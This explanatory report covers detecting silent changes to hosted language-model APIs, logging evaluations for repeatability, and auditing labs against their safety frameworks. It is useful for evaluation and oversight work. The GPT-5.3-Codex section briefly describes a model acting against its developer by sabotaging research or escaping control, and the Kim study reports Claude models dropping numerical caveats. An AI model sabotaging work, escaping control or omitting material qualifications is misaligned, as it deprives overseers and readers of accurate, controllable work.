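
Models choose their words partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt usually differ even if nothing has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares sets of answers. The tester collects one set as a reference and another later, or from another host, then tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

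Their measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from the similarity of two answers, which they count as the number of positions where both have the same token. Then:

MMD = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If nothing has changed, answers resemble those in the other set as much as those in their own, so the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero.

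Suppose a model completes the same sentence three times in May, with "blue sky", "blue sky" and "blue sea", and three times in June, with "blue sea", "grey sea" and "grey sea". If each word is one token, the three pairs of May answers share 2, 1 and 1 tokens, an average of 1.33. The June pairs have the same average. The nine pairs of one May answer and one June answer share 0.67 tokens on average, so the MMD is 1.33 + 1.33 − 2 × 0.67 ≈ 1.33.

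To find out whether 1.33 is unusually large, the tester runs a permutation test, dividing the six answers into two groups of three in every possible way and calculating the MMD each time. Of the 20 divisions, 4 give an MMD of at least 1.33. Chance alone would therefore produce an MMD this large 20% of the time, so the tester needs more answers before reporting a change.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and a watermark, a hidden pattern in word choice that marks text as machine-made. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

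In summer 2024, they tested 31 endpoints, each of them one of four Llama models served by one host. The reference answers came from Meta's published weights. This time they set the false-alarm rate at 1%, repeated each test ten times, and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the repeats found a difference. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity failed every test, and on the Wikipedia prompts its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Even at the most expensive endpoint, a test cost less than a dollar.

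Together AI passed every test, and one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded the company. The researchers disclose this and state that no host saw the results before publication. They also released their code and data, so others can check the result.

### Hosts that try to avoid detection

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues asked whether such tests would catch a host secretly serving a cheaper version of a model. Several simple methods failed. Software trained to tell a quantized model's writing from the original's did no better than chance. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer. On MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% when quantized.

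In tests by Cai and colleagues, Model Equality Testing also did worse than its 77.4% median suggests. Its power to detect 8-bit quantization stayed below 20% for smaller models. They tested only this change, while the median also covered watermarking and a coarser 4-bit format. The test worked better for larger models, but its power fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate, when the host sent only a fifth of requests to the quantized version. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), a later paper on services that pass requests on to other companies' models, addresses this mixed traffic by estimating what share of requests went to a substitute.

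A host can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Trackers should therefore keep some prompts unpublished and replace them from time to time.

An honest host can also fail these tests. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services and to their own copies of the same open-weight models, with random word choice switched off, and the outputs never matched exactly. Different chips and serving software were the likely cause. Comparing a host's answers with its own earlier ones avoids part of this problem but can't show whether the host was originally serving the right model.

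Passing the test is also weak evidence that a model is unchanged. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, and found that the GPT-5 sold by one of them differed from OpenAI's. The paper warns that passing does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

Cai and colleagues think that special hardware offers the strongest guarantee. Some recent chips can run a model in a protected area and produce proof of which code and weights they loaded. Relying on this proof means trusting the chip's manufacturer, rather than trusting the host to report a content hash truthfully. In their trial, running the model this way reduced total output by less than 3% under heavy load, but the method works only if the host agrees to set it up.

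### Cheaper tests for daily use

DailyBench, a monitoring project, ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Two more recent methods need only one token per answer.

The first method uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. Some APIs return the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and store the log probabilities returned. These values vary between identical requests, partly because a server processes each request together with others. The method therefore averages each token's value over several requests and compares the averages. If the average for "Hello" moves from −0.50 to −0.58 and the average for "Hi" from −1.20 to −1.10, the average gap is 0.09.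 A permutation test then shows whether a gap of that size is unusual.

The second method works without log probabilities. At temperature zero, where a model picks its most likely token, most prompts produce the same first token every time, and a slight change to the weights usually doesn't change that token. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost equally likely and the model alternates between them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call these prompts border inputs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change disappears for ordinary prompts but grows without limit for border inputs.

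One test finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one first token. It stores 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, then collects three answers per prompt at every check.

Chauvin and colleagues use three new answers per prompt and average the differences over all five prompts. The simplest rule would report a change whenever a token appears in one set of answers but not the other. But with two equally likely tokens, three new answers will all be the same 25% of the time (2 × ½³), causing a false alarm. Ten answers would reduce this to 0.2%.

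The table compares the methods on slightly altered copies of small open-weight models, some changed by a single step of further training. The score is the chance that a method rates an altered model as more different than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What the API must provide | Requests per hour | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | Text | 100 | 0.88 | $332 |
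| Model Equality Testing | Text | 25 | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 1 | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Temperature near zero and a visible first token | 15 | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The costs use GPT-4.1 prices. The first three scores come from the 2025 study and the last from the 2026 study, which used more models and a wider range of changes, so the gap between 0.92 and 0.90 means little. The costs aren't quite comparable either. At 14 cents a year, log-probability tracking takes ten hours to collect the ten responses its score is based on, while the border-input method completes a full check every hour. Collecting ten responses every hour would raise the cost of log-probability tracking to about $1.40 a year.

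Both methods have also detected apparent changes in commercial services. In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability, and none were at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the researchers asked four hosts about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not give details.

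In the border-input study, Chauvin and colleagues followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One is well supported because it matched Together AI's changelog, which recorded that on 29 January the company redirected requests for `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3` to a different model, `Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512`.

### Following what models refuse

A test that sends only "x" can miss a filter that reacts to particular subjects. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman to look for changes in such filtering. Every two weeks it asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and counts the refusals. The text of the pages stays fixed, so later edits to Wikipedia can't affect the results.

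Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but refusals on some topics rose sharply. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20% in early September, and OpenAI had not announced either change.

These percentages are based on at most ten pages per topic, so the rise on Israel amounts to four pages or fewer, and the rise on abortion to two. AI Watchman also sends each page only once per round, and a model can refuse a page one day and repeat it the next.

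Dai and colleagues checked this by sending four pages to the model 100 times each. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused "History of abortion" every time, "Abortion" 88 times and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, but never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. AI Watchman had never recorded a refusal for "Anti-abortion movements". Either the model had changed since the last round, or the earlier request had been among the one in four that it didn't refuse. Sending each page five times per round would almost remove this doubt, because a page with a 75% refusal rate would avoid refusal all five times only about once in a thousand rounds.

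Nobody had sent the pages 100 times before the spike, so the reruns show how often GPT-4.1 refused them afterwards but not how much the refusal rate had changed. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased. They note that Texas was debating a law on abortion pills that week, but say they can only speculate about a change in OpenAI's policy. A tracker should therefore record the measured refusals and list the policy change as a hypothesis.

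The log-probability study recorded GPT-4.1's responses in August 2025 and flagged no change at any OpenAI endpoint. New weights or a new system prompt would probably have altered the response to "x", so a filter aimed at certain subjects, or chance, better explains the rise in refusals. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies may not have covered the same identifier in the same weeks.

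### What a detected change cannot reveal

Very different events can cause a test of a model's answers to report a change. In 2025, modified system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok chatbot on X three times. In the same year, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded answers for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The weights had not changed in either case, but such a test could have reported a difference each time.

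In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call this the credit assignment problem. They argue that researchers currently have no reliable way to separate a closed model's contribution from that of the system around it. Another possible cause is the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers, and *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a separate audit for that.

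Follow-up tests can still make some causes more likely than others:

| Follow-up test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Send the prompts to another host of the same model | Only the first host's answers changed | Something at the first host |
| Test other models at the same host | They all changed on the same day | Shared software or hardware |
| Compare sensitive and harmless prompts | Only answers to sensitive prompts changed | A filter, or training aimed at those subjects |
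| Compare tokens with their log probabilities | The tokens changed but the numbers did not | The software that converts text to tokens |

The last pattern appeared at the host Chutes during the log-probability study. None of these results is proof, because a host might update its software and a model's weights on the same day. The layer in the tracker's record should stay "unclear" until the company confirms the cause.

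### False alarms

A test with a 1% error rate sounds accurate, but a tracker runs it many times. If it tests 60 identifiers every day and none of them ever changes, it should expect:

60 × 365 × 0.01 = 219 false alarms a year

At least one would occur on 45% of days.

Real changes are probably rarer than false alarms. The log-probability study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, which would be about 52 a year for 60 identifiers. Even if the test caught all 52, 19% of its alarms would be real (52 of 271). The share could be much lower for a tracker that follows developers' own APIs, since the study found no changes at OpenAI.

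Repeating the test removes most false alarms. After each alarm, the tracker collects fresh answers, tests again, and records a change only if both tests agree. If the two tests are independent, the expected number falls to:

60 × 365 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 2.2 false alarms a year

This adds only about 1% to the number of tests, but makes real changes easier to miss. A test that detects 80% of changes will detect the same change twice in a row only 64% of the time. If the change is lasting, the result is mostly a short delay, because the tracker tests again the next day and needs 1.6 days on average to detect it. A change that lasts one day has a 36% chance of being missed.

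A test and its repeat are not fully independent if both use the same stored reference. If the reference answers happened to be unusual, the repeat will tend to give the same false alarm. A large reference collected over several days reduces this risk. Waiting a few hours before the repeat also helps, since a temporary fault or a busy server could affect two tests run minutes apart.

A tracker should measure its own error rate instead of relying on the published one, by running an open-weight model that it knows hasn't changed on its own computer and counting the false alarms. Commercial servers are noisier, so the real rate will probably be higher. For that reason, Chauvin and colleagues used stricter rules outside the laboratory. In the border-input study, they counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days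 after.

A tracker can also combine the methods by running border-input checks every day and using Model Equality Tests, or a set of refusal questions, only on identifiers those checks flag. At the GPT-4.1 prices used above, checking 60 identifiers daily would cost about $5.50 a year with border inputs and about $3,600 with Model Equality Tests using ten answers per prompt.

### When the API lacks the necessary features

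The cheapest tests need log probabilities, which many APIs don't return. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic and Mistral among the companies that did not return them.

Companies can also withdraw features during a study. On 24 September 2025, requests for a single token from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter began to fail because OpenAI now required at least 16 tokens, though OpenAI's own API still accepted single-token requests. The border-input method failed for OpenAI's two `gpt-oss` models on Amazon Bedrock because Bedrock hid the models' reasoning, including the first token they produced.

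Before planning tests of a reasoning model such as GPT-6 Astra, a tracker should check whether the API returns log probabilities and accepts a custom temperature. The first cheap method needs log probabilities, and border inputs are so sensitive only when the temperature is near zero. If neither option is available, the tracker can still compare ordinary text at the default settings, as in Model Equality Testing, or count refusals. If the company then changed the default temperature, the tracker could mistake this for a new model, but customers would be getting different answers either way.

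### Contracts that restrict testing

Some companies' terms could also limit this kind of testing. In their scorecard, Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI instead restrict customers from using their services to build competing products. Among hosts, Together AI also bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

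The scorecard treats both kinds of clause alike, but they pose different risks to a tracker. A nonprofit that sends "x" to a model every hour is plainly benchmarking, so Cohere's wording appears to cover it, but it is much harder to argue that the nonprofit is building a rival product.

Anthropic has enforced such a clause at least once. In July 2025, it cut off OpenAI's access to its API, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns, according to Abraham and Bucknall. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case doesn't show that companies would enforce these terms against an independent tracker. Still, a tracker that depends on one account could lose months of comparable results if the company closed that account.

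Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour that would protect people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company within a fixed period. The non-commercial condition could exclude trackers that sell alerts, even if their tests are sound. The rule would work better if testers could give notice afterwards, because a company that knew about a test in advance could recognise the tracker's requests and treat them differently.

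## Using the record to make evaluations repeatable

A researcher can check a published evaluation in three ways. An exact rerun sends the same questions to the same deployed system to find out whether the original score was partly luck. A varied rerun uses the same model snapshot but changes conditions such as the host or the wording of the prompts, to find out how much the result depends on them. An audit checks the original answers and how the researchers graded them. It needs no access to the model, so it is usually the only option once a developer has shut down a closed model.

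| Aim | What must still exist | What the record must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | The weights and the system around them | Snapshot identifier, host, settings, full prompts, and all known changes since the test |
| Varied rerun | The weights | Snapshot identifier, hosts that still serve it, and the original conditions for comparison |
| Audit | The original answers | Every question and raw answer, the grading rules, and the grade for each answer |

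Nobody outside the host company can guarantee an exact rerun of an evaluation on a hosted model, because the company can change its software without changing the model's identifier. A researcher can still check which changes a tracker recorded between the original evaluation and the rerun, and report them or state that none are known.

### What an evaluator should log

For each request, the evaluator should save:

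- the identifier requested and the identifier returned in the response;
- the host and, for a gateway, the company that ran the model;
- the time, with its time zone;
- the settings, including reasoning effort, length limits and any defaults left unchanged;
- the full text of the system prompt and the question;
- the tools the model could use and the calls it made;
- the raw output, including refusals, errors and cut-off answers.

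The log also needs the version of the harness, the program that gives the model its tasks and records what it does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a harness can matter. On the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, while OpenAI's kept the reasoning and summarised old messages.

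OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, the benchmark's co-founder, accepted general-purpose settings open to all API users. He ruled out only harnesses built for the benchmark. Both scores can therefore be correct, and someone who logged only the model and the benchmark could not explain the 25-point gap.

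Evaluators cannot change some settings. For example, GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, so evaluators should log the temperature as "not adjustable" instead of leaving the field empty.

Evaluators should also keep the log on their own storage. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, where customers could run and store evaluations, to shut down on 30 November 2026. It scheduled reusable prompts, which let a program send a short reference instead of the full text, to end on the same date. After that, a log that held only those references would no longer show what evaluators had asked the model.

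If a second model graded the answers, its requests need the same log, because the developer can change or retire the grader too.

### A study that logged every session

*Editorial routing shapes how computational results are qualified in AI-assisted scientific writing* (Kim, 2026) tested whether Claude models leave caveats out of a scientific paper when told to put the details elsewhere. Each model had to add a sentence about a simulation result that depended heavily on the settings chosen. Claude Sonnet 5 included a numerical caveat in all 30 control sessions, but in none of the 30 sessions where the instructions also assigned the detailed comparison to a group repository.

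A change of model between the two groups of sessions could have produced the same pattern. Kim ran the sessions in several batches through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and recorded which identifier each model name resolved to in every session. Each name always resolved to the same identifier, which makes a switch to another snapshot an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out a change in the surrounding software. Kim also gives the version of Claude Code, 2.1.251, which matters because the tool is part of the system being tested.

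Kim deposited the study's input files, instructions, original outputs, grading decisions and code, so that others can audit the work and regenerate every number from the stored sessions. Kim left mistakes in the published instructions, such as inconsistent section numbers, because the models received them that way. Kim also counted failed sessions separately. In one condition Claude Haiku 4.5 produced usable text in only 27 of 30 attempts, and leaving out the other three without saying so would have hidden a 10% failure rate.

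Other researchers can use the deposited answers to question the grading. Kim counted a caveat only if it explicitly summarised a difference in numbers, so placing a calculated value beside a measured one did not qualify. A critic who finds this too strict can apply a looser rule to the same answers. Kim acknowledges that nobody has completed an independent, blinded human check of the grades. Someone could still do one from the deposited answers after Anthropic has retired all three models.

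### Unpinned models and route receipts

Many programs that call a model would fail the first item on the evaluator's list. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) describe nine poor coding practices in software that uses language models, including "No Model Version Pinning". A program has this fault if it calls a model only by an alias, because nobody can then tie its results to a stable version. They recommend using an identifier that always refers to the same version, saving it with the other details of each run, and making every version update a deliberate, recorded decision.

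Chenail-Larcher and colleagues also built a tool that searches Python code for these nine faults. It found at least one in 73.5% of 692 open-source projects, though that figure doesn't show how many left their models unpinned. That mistake is easy to make, and even their corrected example for a different fault calls `gpt-4o`, the alias they use elsewhere to illustrate missing pinning.

Such a tool needs an up-to-date list of each developer's naming rules. One that looked for a date in the name would wrongly flag `gpt-5.6-sol`, which is a snapshot. Developers can also change prompts and safety filters behind a snapshot, so pinning solves less of the problem than Chenail-Larcher and colleagues imply when they warn about such changes behind an alias.

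In *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, the independent researcher Vincent Schmalbach (2026) suggests that services return a short record, or "route receipt", with each answer to show how they handled the request. The receipt would show whether the model identifier was fixed or moving, whether another model took over, whether a safety measure intervened and whether the answer was complete. It would also list the model requested and the model used, the reasoning effort, the tools and any shortening of the input. If a customer paid for priority service but got standard service because of high demand, the receipt would list both and give the reason.

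A receipt would also record when something did not happen, with entries such as "no fallback". Readers of an ordinary log often have to guess this. Companies could withhold sensitive details, such as a safety filter's threshold, but would have to mark and explain each omission.

Schmalbach checked the documentation of eight platforms and serving programs on 29 April 2026. All eight exposed some of this information, but none provided a complete record for each answer. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock reported the level of service a request received, and OpenRouter returned the name of the model that answered after a fallback.

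The draft makes the fields for the requested and the actual model optional, so a valid receipt could mark the identifier as a moving alias without naming the model behind it. Researchers would need both fields. The developer or host also writes the receipt itself, so it isn't independent proof. Schmalbach acknowledges that even a detailed receipt can't guarantee the same answer again, and had not tested the idea on live systems. Evaluators can already save the fragments that their host returns, without waiting for companies to adopt the draft.

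### The image bug in GPT-6 Sol and Luna

OpenAI fixed the image encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 25 September 2026, three days after releasing the models, without changing either identifier. The company wrote that the fix improved performance on visual tasks, including computer use (operating a computer from screenshots), in the API and in Codex, its programming product.

OpenAI's advice to rerun image evaluations also matters to readers of published scores. Its launch announcement of 22 September, *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, has a section on computer use. OpenAI added an appendix on the two models to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day. Any image tests in either document took place before the fix.

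The bug may also have affected later comparisons. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, and its *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* compares the new model with GPT-6 Sol, including on computer use. Artificial Analysis, an outside testing company, published a similar comparison that day in *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), which put the new model four points ahead on the company's combined index. If either company used GPT-6 Sol scores from before 25 September, part of the gain on image tasks could come from the bug.

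| Published result | Date | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement, computer use | 22 September | Whether the tests ran with the faulty encoding |
| System card appendix on Sol and Luna | 22 September | Whether any test used images |
| GPT-6.1 Sol announcement, computer use | 29 September | When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Sol |
| Artificial Analysis' comparison | 29 September | Which tests used images, and when it tested GPT-6 Sol |

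These scores are in doubt but not necessarily wrong, because OpenAI may have run its own tests on internal software that never had the bug. The bug should not affect text-only results, so the 12-point gain that Artificial Analysis reports on Terminal-Bench, where models work through typed commands, probably still holds. The bug would have lowered the scores of GPT-6 Sol and Luna on ability tests. It could have raised or lowered their scores on safety tests, because a model that can't read a harmful image might fail to refuse, or might give an answer too vague to cause harm.

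A tracker can flag such results automatically if the record for each one includes the model identifier, the test date and whether the test used images. The row for the fix needs its date and the models and type of input affected. The results to recheck are those from tests of `gpt-6-sol` or `gpt-6-luna` that used images and ran on or before 25 September. The 25th is included because the changelog doesn't give the hour of the fix. Image results for these models with no test date should be rechecked too. The tracker should also flag any comparison that uses one of these scores as its baseline.

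Nobody would have learned of the image fix from the system card. OpenAI keeps a change log at the top of the card, and on 22 September it used the log to report corrected health scores for GPT-6 Astra after finding a misconfigured test. The log's latest entry is dated 29 September, but no entry mentions the image fix.

A newer score cannot always replace a doubtful one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report published on 7 October, covers an "October 2026 update" to the two models and has a section on vision. But the API changelog for that day has no entry for either model's identifier, only one for `chat-latest`, the alias that follows ChatGPT. The update therefore probably applied to the versions in ChatGPT, and the new vision results may not describe the models that API customers call.

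### Deciding whether a rerun gave a different result

A rerun will almost always give a slightly different score. In an invented example, a model answers 355 of 500 questions correctly in September (71%) and 380 of 500 in November (76%), under the same identifier. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the difference between two such scores, is:

√(0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 500 + 0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points

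Dividing the five-point difference by the standard error gives a z-score of about 1.8. Researchers usually require at least 1.96, which chance alone would reach in only 5% of comparisons. The scores therefore aren't yet enough to tell whether the model has changed, since the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of half a point to a gain of more than ten.

This calculation treats the two tests as if they used unrelated questions. If the evaluator asked the same 500 both times, pairing the answers can reveal much more. Suppose that 35 answers went from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, which is the same net gain of 25. If nothing had changed, a switch would be equally likely in either direction, so:

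z = (35 − 10) ÷ √(35 + 10) ≈ 3.7

Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand comparisons.

Pairing helps because most questions got the same result both times and so added no noise. If the model's answers had been much less consistent, with 110 improving and 85 getting worse, the gain would still be 25 but z would fall back to about 1.8. This calculation requires a grade for each question, so anyone repeating an evaluation from a paper that reports just "71%" has to use the weaker test.

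Even with a z-score of 3.7, the evaluator has to check the log for changes in the harness, settings or grader before attributing the difference to the model. For the image bug, it also helps to score image and text questions separately, because the fix should have improved only the image scores.

### After GPT-5 shuts down

Any rerun becomes much harder once the snapshot is shut down. OpenAI is due to shut down `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, the first dated snapshot of GPT-5, on 11 December 2026, a little over 16 months after its release. The mini, nano and pro versions of GPT-5 and `o3-2025-04-16` are due to shut down the same day. Customised versions follow the schedule of their base model.

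OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a model is shut down. A large company might manage that, but a student trying to repeat a paper probably can't. Once GPT-5 is shut down, nearly everyone will be able only to audit past results on it, not rerun the evaluations.

An audit can find grading mistakes, arithmetic errors and badly worded questions, but it can't show whether GPT-5 would have answered a clearer question differently or whether a result depended on one phrase in the prompt. It also can't detect runs that the researchers never saved. If they tried five prompts and kept only the one that worked, the saved answers would look sound.

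Outsiders can also audit only what someone has shared. From 11 December, the standard API will no longer offer the probable match for either model in the GPT-5 system card, so outsiders would need OpenAI's raw outputs to check the card's safety scores.

Before a model is shut down, researchers can rerun their most important tests, asking each question several times, and publish the answers with a hash so that others can detect later edits. They can also run the same questions on the old model and its replacement in the same week. OpenAI recommends `gpt-6.1-sol` as the replacement for GPT-5 and advises customers to compare the two on typical requests before switching. Later readers can use these scores to help relate old results to new ones, but not to predict how GPT-5 would have handled a question nobody asked it.

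### Whether reliable research needs open weights

Cases like the loss of GPT-5 lead some researchers to argue for open-weight models. Michaelov and colleagues hold that choosing a closed model is a methodological decision that researchers should justify, and that whether it is acceptable depends on the claim they are making.

They accept closed models for two purposes. One is showing that something is possible, which takes only one documented example. The other is producing candidate solutions that people can check separately. A valid mathematical proof, for example, remains valid when the model that wrote it is no longer available.

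Using closed models to measure behavior is harder to justify. Michaelov and colleagues consider them adequate for this only in principle. The provider would have to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available long enough for most comparisons, and give trustworthy assurances of both. They know of no provider that does all this. Comparing models also requires separating each one from the system around it. The researchers rule out closed models altogether for studying a model's internal workings.

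Some tests also need data that closed models may not provide. For example, a study of medical diagnosis might measure how confident a model is in its first choice. The usual methods rely on the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, but GPT-6 Astra's API doesn't return them. Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute, because the stated figure may not match the underlying probability.

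Pinning meets part of the standard. Anthropic's promise not to change the weights behind an identifier largely meets the first condition. Sixteen months of access to GPT-5 was enough for other teams to repeat a test soon after publication, but not for a five-year study of the model. Customers still have no independent assurance that the named model is the one answering.

Archives meet a different need by preserving a model's responses to the questions someone asked it. Kim's deposited files can support a claim about how Claude Sonnet 5 handled a particular writing task in those sessions, but not about how language models behave in general or why Sonnet 5 left the caveats out.

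Open weights don't guarantee that an evaluation can be repeated either. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a developer can update or withdraw the files, so researchers should record where and when they downloaded them and keep a copy if they can. Even with the same files, differences in hardware and software can change the results.

The published weights may also differ from the ones that earned a score. In April 2025, Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high rank on LMArena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. The ranked model was `Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental`, a version tuned for conversation whose weights Meta had not released. Meta's announcement mentioned an experimental chat version, but many readers took the rank to describe the model they could download. The released version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it.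 LMArena published more than 2,000 of the original comparisons, so people could examine the experimental version's answers even though they couldn't run it. A record with separate entries for the two versions would have linked the score only to the experimental one.

The case for open weights is strongest when researchers want to explain a behaviour or expect others to test their claim years later. It is weaker for studies of the products people use, because someone who wants to know how ChatGPT answers questions about medicines has to test ChatGPT itself. Michaelov and colleagues accept that, if the versioning problem were solved, researchers could evaluate and compare closed systems as commercial products, without claiming to know why those systems behave as they do.

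Researchers who need a closed model can also run an open-weight model through the same harness on their own computer and keep a copy of its files and software. If they rerun both a year later and only the closed model's score changes, the harness and grading are unlikely to be the cause.

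## Using the record to check companies against their rules

The records that help researchers repeat a test can also show whether a company followed its own rules when it released a model. The check has six steps:

1. Fix the release date. Use the day when customers first got the model, and note which version they got.
2. Find every policy in force that day. A company may have a voluntary safety framework and a separate one for regulators, and a capture made a month later may already include a revision.
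3. Copy the exact rule. Separate what triggers it, what the company must then do, the deadline and any exceptions. Note whether the company promised to publish anything, because it can keep a promise to run a test without showing anyone the result.
4. Collect what the company had published by the release date, and log later edits separately.
5. Send the company the rule and a specific question, and store its full reply.
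6. State the finding, and grade the facts separately from the interpretation of the rule.

A tracker needs four findings to cover most cases: "followed", "not followed", "disputed" and "cannot be checked". A case is "disputed" when both sides accept the main facts but read the rule differently, and "cannot be checked" when only the company has the facts needed to decide.

The Midas Project, the watchdog that runs Watchtower, has accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of failing to follow their own frameworks. The findings differ across the three cases.

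### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, was then in force. It sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous capabilities and lists safeguards for each. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale use inside the company. These protect against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research.

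In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out, and said it was activating the associated safeguards. OpenAI also monitored its own staff's use of the model, though not in real time, and acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it argues that its protections are sufficient.

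OpenAI says the rule did not apply. In the card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson said that indirect tests and expert judgment had found no such autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

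The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's risks column, not in its safeguards column. This gives OpenAI a reasonable argument, because a safeguard exists to reduce a risk, and the only risk in that row that involves a model escaping control depends on long-range autonomy. OpenAI also headed the safeguards column "guidelines".

The literal wording favours The Midas Project. OpenAI made the safeguard conditional only on large-scale internal deployment, not on autonomy. The framework's separate entry for long-range autonomy already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked category, so the cybersecurity rule would add little if it also depended on autonomy. At least one outside reader understood the rule this way long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, lists misalignment safeguards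 among the consequences of a High cyber rating, though with the word "probably".

Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence about autonomy was weak. The company wrote in the card that it had no robust tests for autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. It also reported that a US government testing centre saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. That doesn't prove long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, since people had set the tasks, but it makes it harder to accept a confident claim that the model lacked it.

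Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, pointed out that the law lets a company change its plan whenever it needs to, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. OpenAI could have revised the rule before the release, but instead explained the rule's intended meaning in the system card and promised to clarify the framework later. The finding is disputed. Nolan reported that California's Attorney General, who could take the question to court, would not confirm or deny an investigation.

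### Google and the Deep Think update

Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems, on 12 February 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to running new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

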